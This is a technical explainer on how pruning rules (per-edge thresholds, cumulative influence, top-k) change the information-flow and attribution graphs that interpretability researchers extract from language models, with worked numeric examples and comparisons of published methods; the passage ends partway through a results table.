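# How pruning thresholds and edge selection shape information-flow graphs extracted from language models

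## What is an information-flow graph, and why is most of it deleted before anyone looks?

An information-flow graph is a directed graph of the steps a language model takes to reach a prediction. Its nodes are internal states or units of the model, and its edges are the contributions one node makes to another. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models produce their outputs, use these graphs to trace a predicted word back to the parts of the prompt it depends on. The complete graph is nearly always too large to read, so every method includes a rule for deleting most of it, with a setting that the analyst chooses.

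### From a forward pass to a graph

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. In the unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a standard test case in the field, the expected next token is "Mary". A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the successive vectors at one position as a residual stream, which each layer changes only by adding to it.

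Two kinds of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. At the end of the example sentence, a head reads the streams at all the positions so far, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors to the stream at the last position. Without attention, nothing about "Mary" could get to the end of the sentence. A feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It reads the stream there, runs it through a set of artificial neurons and adds the result back. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the stream h after layer ℓ is

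h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Δ_attention(ℓ) + Δ_feed-forward(ℓ)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by a matrix, which yields one number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

A graph is possible because the residual stream is a sum. The final stream is the original token vector plus everything that the heads and feed-forward blocks added at that position, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results. So the logit for "Mary" splits into one term per component, some of which raise it and some of which lower it. Earlier states split in the same way. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) build their graph from this fact in *Sparse or Dense?*. Each node is the residual stream at one position and depth, and each incoming edge carries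 one of the vectors that add up to it. An attention step gives a node one edge per head per source position, plus one for what the stream already held. A feed-forward step gives it two edges, one for the block's output and one for the stream before the block.

In a small model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the last token of a 20-token prompt receives 12 × 20 + 1 = 241 edges at every attention step. The total over all positions and layers is about 31,000, since each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This total also depends on how attention edges are drawn. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) adds the heads together and draws one attention edge per pair of positions, which would reduce the total for the same model and prompt to about 3,000.

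The additions are exact, but the vectors being added are not simple functions of the prompt. The weight a head gives to "Mary" depends non-linearly on the streams, and a normalisation step rescales the stream before a component reads it. Analysts commonly get round this by fixing the attention weights and scaling factors at the values they took on the prompt being studied, so the graph records a single run. In a joint review by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces". A graph of this kind can show how a model computed 57 + 39 without directly showing how it adds numbers in general.

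### Why nobody looks at the whole graph

Heads and feed-forward blocks are coarse units that each do many unrelated jobs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build their graphs from finer units called features. A feature is learned, rarely active, and meant to represent one concept, such as a particular sport. The researchers train a replacement model, a copy of the original in which features replace the feed-forward blocks. For each prompt, they use this model to produce an attribution graph, whose nodes are mostly features and whose edges are the nodes' direct linear effects on one another.

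About a hundred features are active at each token position, and each can affect any active feature in a later layer at the same or a later position. The number of possible edges therefore grows with the square of the number of features. Twenty tokens with a hundred features each make 2,000 nodes and roughly a million possible edges. Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges. Pruning shrinks their graphs, but a pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and they built an interactive viewer to explore it.

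Pruning makes the graph readable, but it also rests on a hypothesis. Ferrando and Voita acknowledge that every edge is present during a forward pass, but expect the computations that matter for any one prediction to form a small portion of the graph. If they are wrong, pruning removes computations that matter along with those that don't, and readers can't tell from the pruned graph alone whether this has happened.

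"Pruning" also has an older meaning in machine learning that is easy to confuse with this one. Engineers prune a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to make the model smaller or faster, and this produces a different model. *The Sparsity Whisperer* gives figures for weight pruning in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta.

*The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports that when a method called SparseGPT sets half of that model's weights to zero, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises from 2.64 to 4.94, and the average over six benchmarks falls from 70.6 to 65.8. Deleting 99% of the edges of an attribution graph, by contrast, doesn't change the model or its answers, so an analyst can't tell from the model's behaviour that they have pruned too hard.

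In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) train models from the start with most weights held at zero, leaving as few as about one in a thousand non-zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the zero weights contribute nothing to the model's behaviour. In contrast, an edge missing from a pruned graph of an ordinary model may have contributed something, but less than the pruning rule required.

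### Scoring first, then selecting

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure as two stages: score the parts of the graph, then select some of them. An edge score is a number for how important an edge is, and methods compute it in quite different ways. Some compare the vector on an edge with the sum it flows into. Others use ablation, which means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. The contribution is set to zero or replaced with another value, such as an average or its value on a different prompt. To save compute, some methods estimate the effect of each ablation without running it.

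Selection uses the scores to decide which edges to keep. The kept edges form the retained subgraph, which is called a circuit when someone claims that it carries out a particular behaviour. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) note in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that researchers have focused on scoring and paid limited attention to selection, mostly taking the top n edges or using a simple greedy procedure. This is a little surprising, since changing the selection rule can change the size of the retained subgraph even when every score stays the same.

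The usual check on the result is faithfulness: how closely the model's output with only the retained subgraph intact matches its full output, on a stated measure. Arad and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the measure (in their case a gap between the logits of two competing answers), C is the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the empty circuit, with everything ablated. If the gap is 4 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit under test, faithfulness is 0.75.

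### Three rules on one list of scores

Suppose a scoring method has given five edges the scores 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.08, which add up to 1.

Three pruning rules keep the highest-scoring edges and differ only in where they stop. Suppose the scores sum to 1 and the three largest are 0.40, 0.25 and 0.15. A per-edge threshold keeps every edge whose score exceeds a fixed value τ, so τ = 0.2 keeps two edges. A cumulative threshold keeps the top edges up to a set share of the total score. The running total is 0.40, 0.65, 0.80, so a threshold of 80% keeps three. Top-k selection keeps the k highest-scoring edges, whatever their scores, so k = 4 keeps four.

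Now suppose that the same total falls evenly on ten edges with a score of 0.10 each, and leave the settings alone.

| Rule and setting | Five unequal scores | Ten scores of 0.10 | What the rule holds constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-edge threshold, τ = 0.2 | 2 edges kept | none | the minimum strength of an edge |
| Cumulative threshold, 80% | 3 edges kept | 8 edges | the share of the total score |
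| Top-k, k = 4 | 4 edges kept | 4 edges, an arbitrary four | the size of the graph |

Pruning can be most misleading when the scores are evenly spread. The per-edge threshold then removes every edge, as if nothing had contributed to the prediction. The cumulative threshold keeps many edges, which is at least a hint that the contributions were diffuse. Top-k selection keeps four edges in both cases, so the two graphs look equally orderly, although the four edges hold 92% of the total score in the concentrated case and 40% in the evenly spread one.

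The way the code handles ties also affects what is kept. In Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode, the routine for nodes would keep eight of ten tied items at 80%, as in the table. The routine for edges would keep all ten, because it converts the 80% share into a cut-off score and keeps everything at or above it. Exact ties are presumably rare in real graphs, but near-ties cause a similar problem for top-k selection, since a tiny change in the scores can swap one edge for another.

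Well-known work uses each of these rules. Ferrando and Voita apply a per-edge threshold to extract what they call information flow routes, and Ameisen and colleagues prune attribution graphs by cumulative influence. The benchmark that Arad and colleagues describe takes the top k components at nine fixed sizes, often using scores from a method called edge attribution patching. Methods can also require the surviving edges to connect to the prediction. Ferrando and Voita start at the output and work backwards, so their method can remove a strong edge because the node it feeds has already been removed.

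### Shown, sufficient, used

Any pruned graph therefore raises two questions. The first is how much the conclusions drawn from it would change under another reasonable value of τ or k. The second is whether the graph is sparse because the model's computation was sparse or only because pruning removed most of the edges.

"The model uses a small circuit" can mean three different things. It can mean that the graph shows few edges, which an analyst can make true of any model by raising the threshold. It can mean that few edges suffice, so the output stays nearly the same when those edges are kept and the rest are ablated. Or it can mean that the model used few edges in the original run. Even if few edges suffice, the others were present in that run and may have contributed to the output.

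An invented case shows how the last two can differ. Suppose two attention heads both copy "Mary" to the end of the example sentence, and either alone is enough to make "Mary" the top prediction. If an analyst keeps only the first head, the model still predicts "Mary", so that head's edges are sufficient. But in the original run both heads added their vectors to the stream, and the model used both. Kervadec and colleagues explicitly distinguish a sufficient subgraph, which reproduces the output, from a necessary one. To test necessity, they remove only the subgraph's edges and measure how far the output degrades. In the invented case, that test would correctly find the first head unnecessary, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the head did nothing. In real models, later components also sometimes compensate for an ablation, an effect known as self-repair, which Ferrando and colleagues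 list among the limits of such experiments.

Gao and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the circuits in their weight-sparse models. Ablating everything outside a circuit preserved task performance, and deleting the circuit's few nodes severely damaged it. Evidence for small circuits is weaker in ordinary models. Kervadec and colleagues adapted Ferrando and Voita's tracing method, changed how it scores edges, and applied it to 13 models. They concluded that computation in language models is generally dense, though the density varies considerably between inputs.

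## How does a cut-off on each edge produce an information flow route?

Ferrando and Voita designed information flow routes to extract a graph for any prediction from a single forward pass. Their algorithm's only setting is a threshold τ, which it compares with each edge's share of the total contribution to the node the edge feeds. It never compares edges that feed different nodes, and most of the oddities of the resulting graphs follow from these local comparisons.

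### Tracing back from the prediction

The search starts at a single node, the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. The algorithm scores every edge coming into that node, keeps the edges that score above τ, and moves to the nodes those edges come from. It repeats this at each new node until there are none left to visit, which normally happens at the vectors for the input tokens.

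When GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, processes the sentence that ends in "Mary", the top node has the two incoming edges of a feed-forward step, which both lead down to the same node. Their shares add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, and the search can always continue to that node if τ is below 0.5.

With a 20-token prompt, the attention step has 241 vectors. One is the residual connection, which carries what the stream already held. Heads move the other 240 from source positions, and Ferrando and Voita call each of these a sub-edge. The algorithm scores all 241 vectors, deletes those that score below the threshold τ, and rescales the remaining scores so that they add up to 1 again. It then sums the scores over heads. If two heads both move something from "Mary", and their rescaled scores are 0.10 and 0.06, the graph has one edge from "Mary" with an importance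 of 0.16.

Ferrando and Voita write that deleting sub-edges before the sum made no significant difference in their experiments, though they give no figures. Deleting them at that stage could matter a good deal in principle, as an example below shows.

The procedure assumes that attention and feed-forward blocks run one after the other. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) traced routes through 40 training snapshots of the open model OLMo-7B, plus the finished model. They couldn't repeat the analysis on the Pythia models, which run the two blocks in parallel.

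### What the score measures

The score comes from ALTI, an attribution method from 2022. Suppose a node's vector y is the sum of incoming vectors z₁, z₂ and so on up to zₘ. Then

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y)

where ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. The closer z lies to the sum, the higher its score. A vector whose distance from y is at least the length of y gets zero.

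The formula adds up a contribution from each coordinate. Where z has the same sign as y and is no larger in size, the coordinate adds the size of z to the score. Where z has the opposite sign, or where y is zero, the coordinate subtracts the size of z. Where z has the same sign as y but is larger in size, the coordinate adds twice the size of y, minus the size of z. Proximity therefore measures how much z agrees with the final sum minus how much it disagrees, and the max sets any negative total to zero.

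Here is a small example with three incoming vectors, whose sum is y = (4, 2, 0).

| Incoming vector | Proximity to y | Share by proximity | L1 norm | Share by L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ = (3, 1, 0) | 4 | 1.00 | 4 | 0.50 |
| z₂ = (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| z₃ = (0, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |

For z₂, the first coordinate adds 1 and the third subtracts 1, so they cancel. The second and third coordinates of z₃ cancel in the same way. Any positive τ below 1 therefore leaves a single edge, and the node appears to have only one source. If each edge is instead scored by its L1 norm divided by the total, all three edges remain at τ = 0.04.

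Dropping z₂ and z₃ changes the sum from (4, 2, 0) to (3, 1, 0), a loss of (1, 1, 0), or a third of the L1 norm of y. This loss occurs because only the third coordinates of z₂ and z₃ cancel. Keeping one of the two vectors doesn't reduce the error. For example, z₁ + z₂ = (4, 1, 1) is as far from y as z₁ alone, because z₃ no longer cancels the 1 in the third coordinate.

The algorithm keeps an edge only if its importance is strictly greater than τ, so it drops an edge with a score of zero even at τ = 0. An analyst who sets the threshold to zero may therefore still see only part of the graph.

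A contribution that opposes the sum also gets zero. Suppose the vectors (5, 0) and (−2, 0) add up to y = (3, 0). The first has a proximity of 1 and the second has 0, so the first gets the whole share, even though the node would hold (5, 0) without the second. A component that works by reducing what another component wrote can therefore be missing from the graph.

Kervadec and colleagues replaced proximity with the L1 norm in their 2026 study because they found that proximity was a poor indicator of how well the model's output was preserved.

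The formula also has no term for the predicted word. It measures each edge against the whole vector at a node, and the search starts from the final stream, which determines the logits of all the tokens in the vocabulary. A route for "Mary" therefore traces the state from which the model predicted "Mary", rather than the choice of that word. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses information flow routes as a baseline for tracing predictions back to input tokens. As expected from the formula, on control prompts in which no name repeats, the routes gave one of the names the same credit whether the target answer was that name or a different one.

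### What a local cut-off deletes

Since the shares at a node add up to 1, a threshold limits how many edges can pass. At τ = 0.04, at most 24 edges can pass, because 25 shares above 0.04 would add up to more than 1. The limit doesn't depend on how many edges the node had before pruning.

If attention accounts for all of a node's importance, spread evenly over the 240 sub-edges of the 20-token prompt, each sub-edge has a share of about 0.004, and a threshold of 0.01 deletes them all. If the residual connection instead holds half of the importance, each sub-edge has a share of about 0.002. The algorithm deletes the sub-edges and rescales what remains, so the residual connection's share rises from 0.5 to 1. The graph then shows a single line running straight down and no contribution from attention at that layer, although attention supplied half of the node's importance.

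The order of operations matters here. If the algorithm summed over heads first, each of the 20 source positions would score 12 × 0.2%, or about 2.5%, and at τ = 0.01 all 20 attention edges would stay instead of none, with the same scores and threshold. Ferrando and Voita saw no significant difference in practice, presumably because real attention scores are much less even than in this example.

Prompt length has a similar effect. In a model of the same size, lengthening the prompt from 20 to 200 tokens raises the number of sub-edges into the last position to 2,400 and cuts their average share by a factor of ten, so a fixed τ becomes a much stricter test. Routes drawn at the same τ therefore aren't directly comparable when the prompts differ in length or the models differ in number of heads.

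A local cut-off can also keep edges that hardly matter to the prediction. For example, if a path has three edges, each with a share of 0.05 at the node it feeds, all three pass a threshold of 0.04. The node at the far end accounts for the product of these shares, 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.01% of the final vector, but the drawing includes it in the route like any other node.

A cut-off on each edge can also exclude a node that contributes heavily to the output. Suppose an early node supplies all the content of 25 intermediate nodes, each of which has a share of 0.03 at the output. Added up over all paths, the early node accounts for 75% of the output. At τ = 0.04, the algorithm deletes all 25 edges into the output, so it never reaches the early node.

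ALTI propagates contributions through the whole model. Ferrando and Voita took only its definition of the contribution between two connected nodes, so an edge's importance in their graph reflects only its contribution to the node directly above it. Ameisen and colleagues prune attribution graphs by cumulative influence, which takes whole paths into account.

Lowering the threshold τ can only add edges to the route, because edges are compared with τ before any rescaling and the search still reaches every node it reached at the higher threshold. For the same model and prompt, the route at τ = 0.04 is therefore always contained in the route at τ = 0.01.

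### Heads and feed-forward blocks under one threshold

The graph treats a feed-forward block as a whole but splits an attention step into hundreds of separate sub-edges. Ferrando and Voita note that feed-forward blocks generally score higher than heads for this reason. They suggest that one could set separate thresholds for the two, but say they didn't try this.

The two edges at a feed-forward step have an average share of 0.5 of the total, while the 241 edges at the attention step of the 20-token prompt average about 0.004. A threshold of 0.04 is therefore less than a tenth of the average feed-forward share but almost ten times the average attention share. As a result, feed-forward blocks will tend to stay in the graph and individual heads will tend to drop out, even if attention as a whole contributes just as much.

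A threshold of τ = 0.01 keeps a feed-forward block with a share of 0.5, but it could delete the whole block if the block were split into neurons. If 1,000 neurons made up the block and contributed equally and in the same direction, each would have a share of 0.0005, which is below the threshold.

A further complication is that a group's proximity score isn't always the sum of its members' scores. In the example with three vectors, z₂ and z₃ each have a proximity of 0, but their sum (1, 1, 0) has a proximity of 2. If they had come from one undivided component, it would have had a third of the importance and passed every threshold that Ferrando and Voita used. The scores differ because cancellation within an undivided component happens before scoring, while sub-edges are scored separately.

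Hakimi and colleagues encountered the size problem when they sorted the components of OLMo-7B by role. They recorded which heads and feed-forward blocks appeared in the routes for each token of sentences about facts, such as capitals and book authors. A head got a role if it appeared more than 10% of the time across the relevant tokens, while a feed-forward block had to appear more than 90% of the time. In the finished model, 423 of the 1,024 heads had some role, and all 32 feed-forward blocks contributed to the answers, mostly in a general role.

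They write that the feed-forward blocks could be seen as a steady backbone, but caution that the high cut-off may exaggerate how general the blocks look, and that grouping components into larger units makes the analysis more likely to classify them as general. They also report that moving the 10% cut-off within a reasonable range didn't change the overall trends. That is a useful check, but it only covers how often a component has to appear in the routes, and a separate threshold decides whether it appears at all.

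### Settings and findings in the 2024 experiments

Ferrando and Voita used three values of τ. The last two columns are calculated assuming a 20-token prompt and 12 heads per layer. Llama 2 has more heads, so the last column understates how strict the threshold is for that model.

| What they extracted | τ | Most edges that can pass at one node | τ relative to an even share at an attention step |
|---|---|---|---|
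| Drawn routes, GPT-2 Small | 0.04 | 24 | about 10 times |
| Head frequencies, GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | 33 | about 7 times |
| Head frequencies and drawn routes, Llama 2-7B | 0.01 | 99 | about 2.4 times |

The task with Mary and John, known as indirect object identification, was a natural first test because Wang and colleagues had already published a circuit for it. They found the circuit with activation patching, an ablation that replaces a component's output with its value on another prompt. Ferrando and Voita extracted routes for many such sentences and counted how often each head was active, meaning at least one of its sub-edges was in the route. The routes consisted largely of heads from the published circuit, but they also included several heads outside it that were active nearly every time.

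These extra heads turned out to be generic. Ferrando and Voita repeated the count on contrastive prompts, which use three different names instead of repeating one, and subtracted one set of frequencies from the other. The extra heads disappeared, and so did heads that attend to the previous token, which had been active on both kinds of prompt. Patching measures the difference between a prompt and its contrast from the start, so we would expect it to miss components needed for both prompts. On this account, the two methods measure different things, and a route will be larger than a patching circuit for the same task.

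The second task, greater-than, uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 32. The earlier patching study, by Hanna and colleagues, used prompts with a starting year ending in 01 as the contrast. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads mattered for those prompts as for the originals, which makes sense because a model still has to rule out 00. When they changed the ending to 00, the heads associated with greater-than became less important.

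They take this as evidence that patching is fragile, because its results depend on a contrast that a person has to choose. That seems right, but the same criticism applies equally to their own subtraction, which gave different results for 01 and 00. A route without any subtraction avoids the choice but includes all the generic heads.

The agreement with known circuits supports the claim that proximity picks up real structure, and routes in OPT-125m, another small model, looked similar. But the comparison is between sets of heads, so it doesn't test the edges that connect them. It also rests on τ = 0.03, the only setting at which Ferrando and Voita report head frequencies on these tasks. A head needs only one sub-edge above the threshold to count as active, so every head's frequency stays the same or rises as τ falls, and at a low enough value many more heads would join the generic ones.

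Speed was the clearest advantage. Extracting the routes for a batch of 50 sentences took 5 seconds, while an automated patching method called ACDC needed 8 minutes on one GPU, according to its developers. Because route extraction makes no interventions, self-repair can't distort its scores, but the scores also can't show what would happen if someone removed a component.

Ferrando and Voita used Meta's 2023 model Llama 2-7B to analyse 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text, as well as set tasks. Attention heads were active more often in the lower layers than in the upper ones. Heads that mainly read the previous token and heads that join the pieces of a split word were among the most important in their layers. Other heads were specialised, and some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on web text.

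At the first full stop in a text, the route in most layers is just the residual connection, even at τ = 0.01. For later tokens, this position works much like the special token that marks the beginning of the text. This happens even when the full stop doesn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas".

The evenly spread example above would also produce an untouched residual line, so the drawing alone can't establish that the model did little there. Better evidence is the average importance of each component, which Ferrando and Voita computed from the full graph before pruning. For these full stops, the averages are near zero in most layers for both heads and feed-forward blocks. The feed-forward blocks enter the graph undivided, so their low scores can't come from splitting a large contribution into many small ones. The proximity measure could still miss contributions that point away from the sum,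 but the sparse picture here doesn't depend on τ.

### How later work has handled the threshold

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a viewer from Ferrando and Voita's group that lets users raise or lower the importance threshold τ and redraws the graph with fewer or more edges. Users can therefore check in a few seconds whether a given edge is still there at a slightly different τ. The graph shows each feed-forward block as a single node, but clicking on the block lists the neurons that contributed most to it.

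*The Same But Different* (2024) used both information flow routes and a form of patching to study how language models handle different languages. According to the paper, the routes tend to contain more generic components and produce larger circuits, which fits the results on indirect object identification. Except where the paper notes otherwise, both methods gave results consistent with its main claims. Such agreement probably supports a finding better than any single choice of threshold does.

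*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind the shared task that Arad and colleagues describe, doesn't use τ. To compare methods without the threshold affecting the result, it evaluates circuits at a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the edges up to the full graph. For most methods, these circuits can be built by taking the top-scoring edges. This doesn't work for information flow routes because the scores add up to 1 at every node, so an edge with a share of 0.5 at an unimportant early node would outrank an edge with a share of 0.05 at the output. *MIB* instead uses a greedy search for these routes, which starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that connects to the circuit so far.

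Mueller and colleagues got mixed results with information flow routes. One of their measures is the gap between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's across all circuit sizes, where 0 is best. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, information flow routes scored 0.42, compared with 0.75 for random circuits and 0.03 for edge attribution patching. On the same task in Llama 3.1 8B, they scored 0.83, worse than random circuits at 0.74. On arithmetic in that model, they scored 0.22, much better than random circuits at 0.75. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the method is weaker than attribution patching but significantly better than random in most cases.

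The test may be somewhat unfair to information flow routes. The benchmark ablates edges by giving them their values from a contrastive prompt, so removing a generic edge that behaves the same on both prompts has little effect on a circuit's performance. A method that includes generic edges has room for fewer of the edges that affect its score. This could explain some of the gap between its score and that of attribution patching, but is unlikely to explain a score below random.

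Information flow routes are still used to trace outputs to input tokens, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) lists them among the methods for doing so in generative models. The most systematic later work on the effect of τ is by Kervadec and colleagues, who extracted graphs at 15 threshold levels. They used the L1 norm instead of proximity, so their results don't show how routes scored by proximity would respond to the same changes.

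## How does pruning by cumulative influence produce a readable attribution graph?

Before deleting anything from an attribution graph, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by how strongly it affects the prediction over all paths. They then keep the top nodes up to about 80% of the total score, and the top edges between those nodes up to about 98%. Scoring nodes this way avoids two errors of a cut-off on each edge, which can keep a node that accounts for 0.01% of the output and lose one that accounts for 75%.

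### From edge weights to influence

An attribution graph has four types of node: prompt tokens, active features, output logits and error nodes. An error node represents the part of a feed-forward block's output that the features do not reproduce. Token and error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path traced back from a logit ends at one of them.

The weight of an edge from a feature is that feature's activation multiplied by a number that is fixed for the prompt. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the number from which the model computes its activation. Some weights are negative because features can suppress one another.

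To get from weights to scores, Ameisen's team first replace every weight with its absolute value. They then divide the weights coming into each node by their sum, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. Call the resulting table of shares A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. Multiplying A by itself gives the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

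B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because edges only run forward through the model. If the longest path has n edges, every power of A above n is zero, so (I − A)(I + A + … + Aⁿ) = I, and the formula on the right follows.

A node's influence is the average of its entries in the logits' rows of B, weighted by each logit's probability. It is also the chance that a backward random walk passes through the node. The walk starts at a logit, picked according to its probability, and at each step follows an incoming edge with a chance equal to that edge's share.

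Because the logits are weighted by probability, the graph covers several possible next words. The 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied gives "basketball" a probability of 65% when it completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Features related to basketball have positive edges to that logit and negative edges to the "football" logit, and both add to the features' influence.

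### Where the cut falls in a small example

Suppose a graph has one logit, with a probability of 1, that receives 0.6 of its input from feature a, 0.3 from feature b and 0.1 from feature c. Token t1 supplies all of a's input, token t2 supplies all of c's, and each token supplies half of b's.

| Node | Calculation | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.75 | 37.5% |
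| a | 0.6 | 0.60 | 67.5% |
| b | 0.3 | 0.30 | 82.5% |
| t2 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 | 0.25 | 95% |
| c | 0.1 | 0.10 | 100% |

The published pseudocode keeps nodes as long as the cumulative share of influence is no higher than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.80, it keeps t1 and a, so the graph shows a single route from t1 through a to the logit. At 0.85, it also keeps b, which adds a second route. Token t2 is missing from both graphs, although a quarter of the prediction traces back to it, and appears only at 0.95.

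The influences add up to 2 because every walk in this graph passes through two nodes after leaving the logit. In general, the total equals the average walk length. A threshold of 80% therefore doesn't preserve 80% of the paths, and here it preserves one complete path with a strength of 0.6. Ameisen and colleagues write that the thresholds correspond only "very roughly speaking" to a percentage of influence.

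After pruning nodes, the algorithm prunes edges. It rescales the inputs to each surviving node so that they add up to 1 again, then scores each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it feeds. This score is the chance that the random walk uses the edge. With t1, a and b left, the edges through a score 0.67 each and the edges through b score 0.33 each. A threshold of 98% keeps all four. Using the rescaled shares, t1 accounts for the whole prediction, compared with 75% in the full graph.

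Pruning by cumulative influence gives better results in the cases that caused trouble for a per-edge threshold. In one case, an early node supplies all the content of 25 intermediate nodes, each with a share of 0.03 at the output. If many smaller token and error nodes supply the remaining quarter of the output, the early node has an influence of 0.75 and ranks first. The influence of all nodes totals 1.75, so an 80% threshold keeps the early node and 21 of the 25 intermediate ones. In another case, the node at the end of a path with three shares of 0.05 has an influence of about 0.0001 and ranks near the bottom.

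Unlike tracing back from the output, ranking nodes over the whole graph doesn't guarantee that the surviving nodes connect to anything. In the small example, a threshold of 0.40 would keep only t1, with no path to the logit.

### Defaults and exemptions in the released code

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that applies the same pruning algorithm to open models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its documentation gives default pruning thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. The example code in their paper uses 0.95 for edges, so graphs from the same library don't necessarily share a setting.

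The library applies two other limits before pruning. It traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. By default, it also includes at most 7,500 feature nodes. With a hundred active features per token, a 75-token prompt would reach that maximum, and longer prompts would lose features before the 80% rule applied.

According to the documentation, the node setting keeps nodes with cumulative influence at or above the threshold. This probably means that it keeps the smallest set of top-ranked nodes whose combined influence reaches the threshold, including the node that brings the total up to it. On that reading, b would already be in the graph at 0.80. Adding or removing one node seldom matters in a graph with thousands of nodes, but in a small graph that node can be a whole route.

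The pseudocode by Ameisen and colleagues lets the cut remove any node, but a working program must exempt at least the logits. A logit has no influence on itself, so it would otherwise rank last, and the cut would delete the prediction that the graph is meant to explain. If the program exempted the tokens as well, t2 in the example would appear at 0.80, but with no edges, because the only features it feeds would be gone. One line of the pseudocode also multiplies B the wrong way round, which would give every node a score of zero, but the text correctly describes the calculation as an average of the logits' rows.

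### Contributions that cancel

Suppose a feature receives +5 from source p, −4 from q and +1 from r, which gives it a pre-activation of 2. After taking absolute values, the shares are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Together p and q contribute +1, the same as r, but they are assigned 90% of the feature's influence, which is then divided among the nodes upstream of them.

There is a good argument for taking absolute values, because q lowers the pre-activation from 6 to 2. Under Ferrando and Voita's proximity score, this inhibition would tend to disappear from the graph. Setting negative weights to zero, which Ameisen and colleagues mention as an alternative, would have the same drawback, since q's share would be zero and p's would rise to 0.83.

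Absolute values work less well when effects cancel across paths. Suppose a source s is the only input to two features, u and v, which each have a share of 0.3 at the logit. If u raises the logit by as much as v lowers it, s has no net effect on the logit, but its influence is 0.6, which would put it near the top of most rankings. Influence also has no sign, so a ranking by influence alone can't separate the features that support a prediction from those that oppose it.

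Many small contributions that largely cancel can also make the computation look more spread out than the net effects are, because each edge's share is based on absolute weights. If a feature receives one edge of weight 1 and 200 edges of weight 0.01, half of them negative, the small edges cancel exactly and the pre-activation is 1. But the absolute weights add up to 3, so the main edge's share is only a third. With this kind of cancellation, the cumulative rule has to keep more nodes to reach 80%.

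### Two scores for what is left

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how well a graph accounts for a prediction. Both compare influence from features and tokens with influence from error nodes. When they score a pruned graph, they count every deleted node as an error node.

The replacement score is the fraction of paths, weighted by strength, that run from a logit all the way back to a token without ending at an error. In terms of the random walk, it is the chance that the walk ends at a token. The completeness score gives partial credit. It takes the fraction of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, and averages these fractions with each node weighted by its influence:

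completeness = Σ influence(t) × (1 − error share of t) / Σ influence(t)

The sums run over the nodes t that have inputs, and weight each logit by its probability. In the small example at a threshold of 0.80, the logit gets 0.6 of its input from surviving nodes and node a gets all of its input from them, so completeness is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1) / 1.6 = 0.75. The replacement score is 0.60. At a threshold of 0.85, completeness rises to 0.87 and the replacement score to 0.75.

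The two scores can differ a lot because a longer path has more chances to run into an error. If every step loses a fifth of the path's remaining strength to errors, a two-step path keeps 64% of its strength and a four-step path keeps 41%. On a prompt from a patent, a graph made with cross-layer features, which can write to all later layers, had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With features that each write to a single layer, completeness was 0.78 but the replacement score was only 0.37.

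Both scores are calculated from the graph, without running the model with only the surviving nodes, so a completeness of 0.70 doesn't mean that those nodes alone would reproduce 70% of the model's behaviour.

### How the graph shrinks as the threshold falls

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one acronym-completion prompt at four node thresholds. The last column is calculated from their figures.

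| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness | Completeness lost per 10 nodes removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | – |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.004 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.016 |
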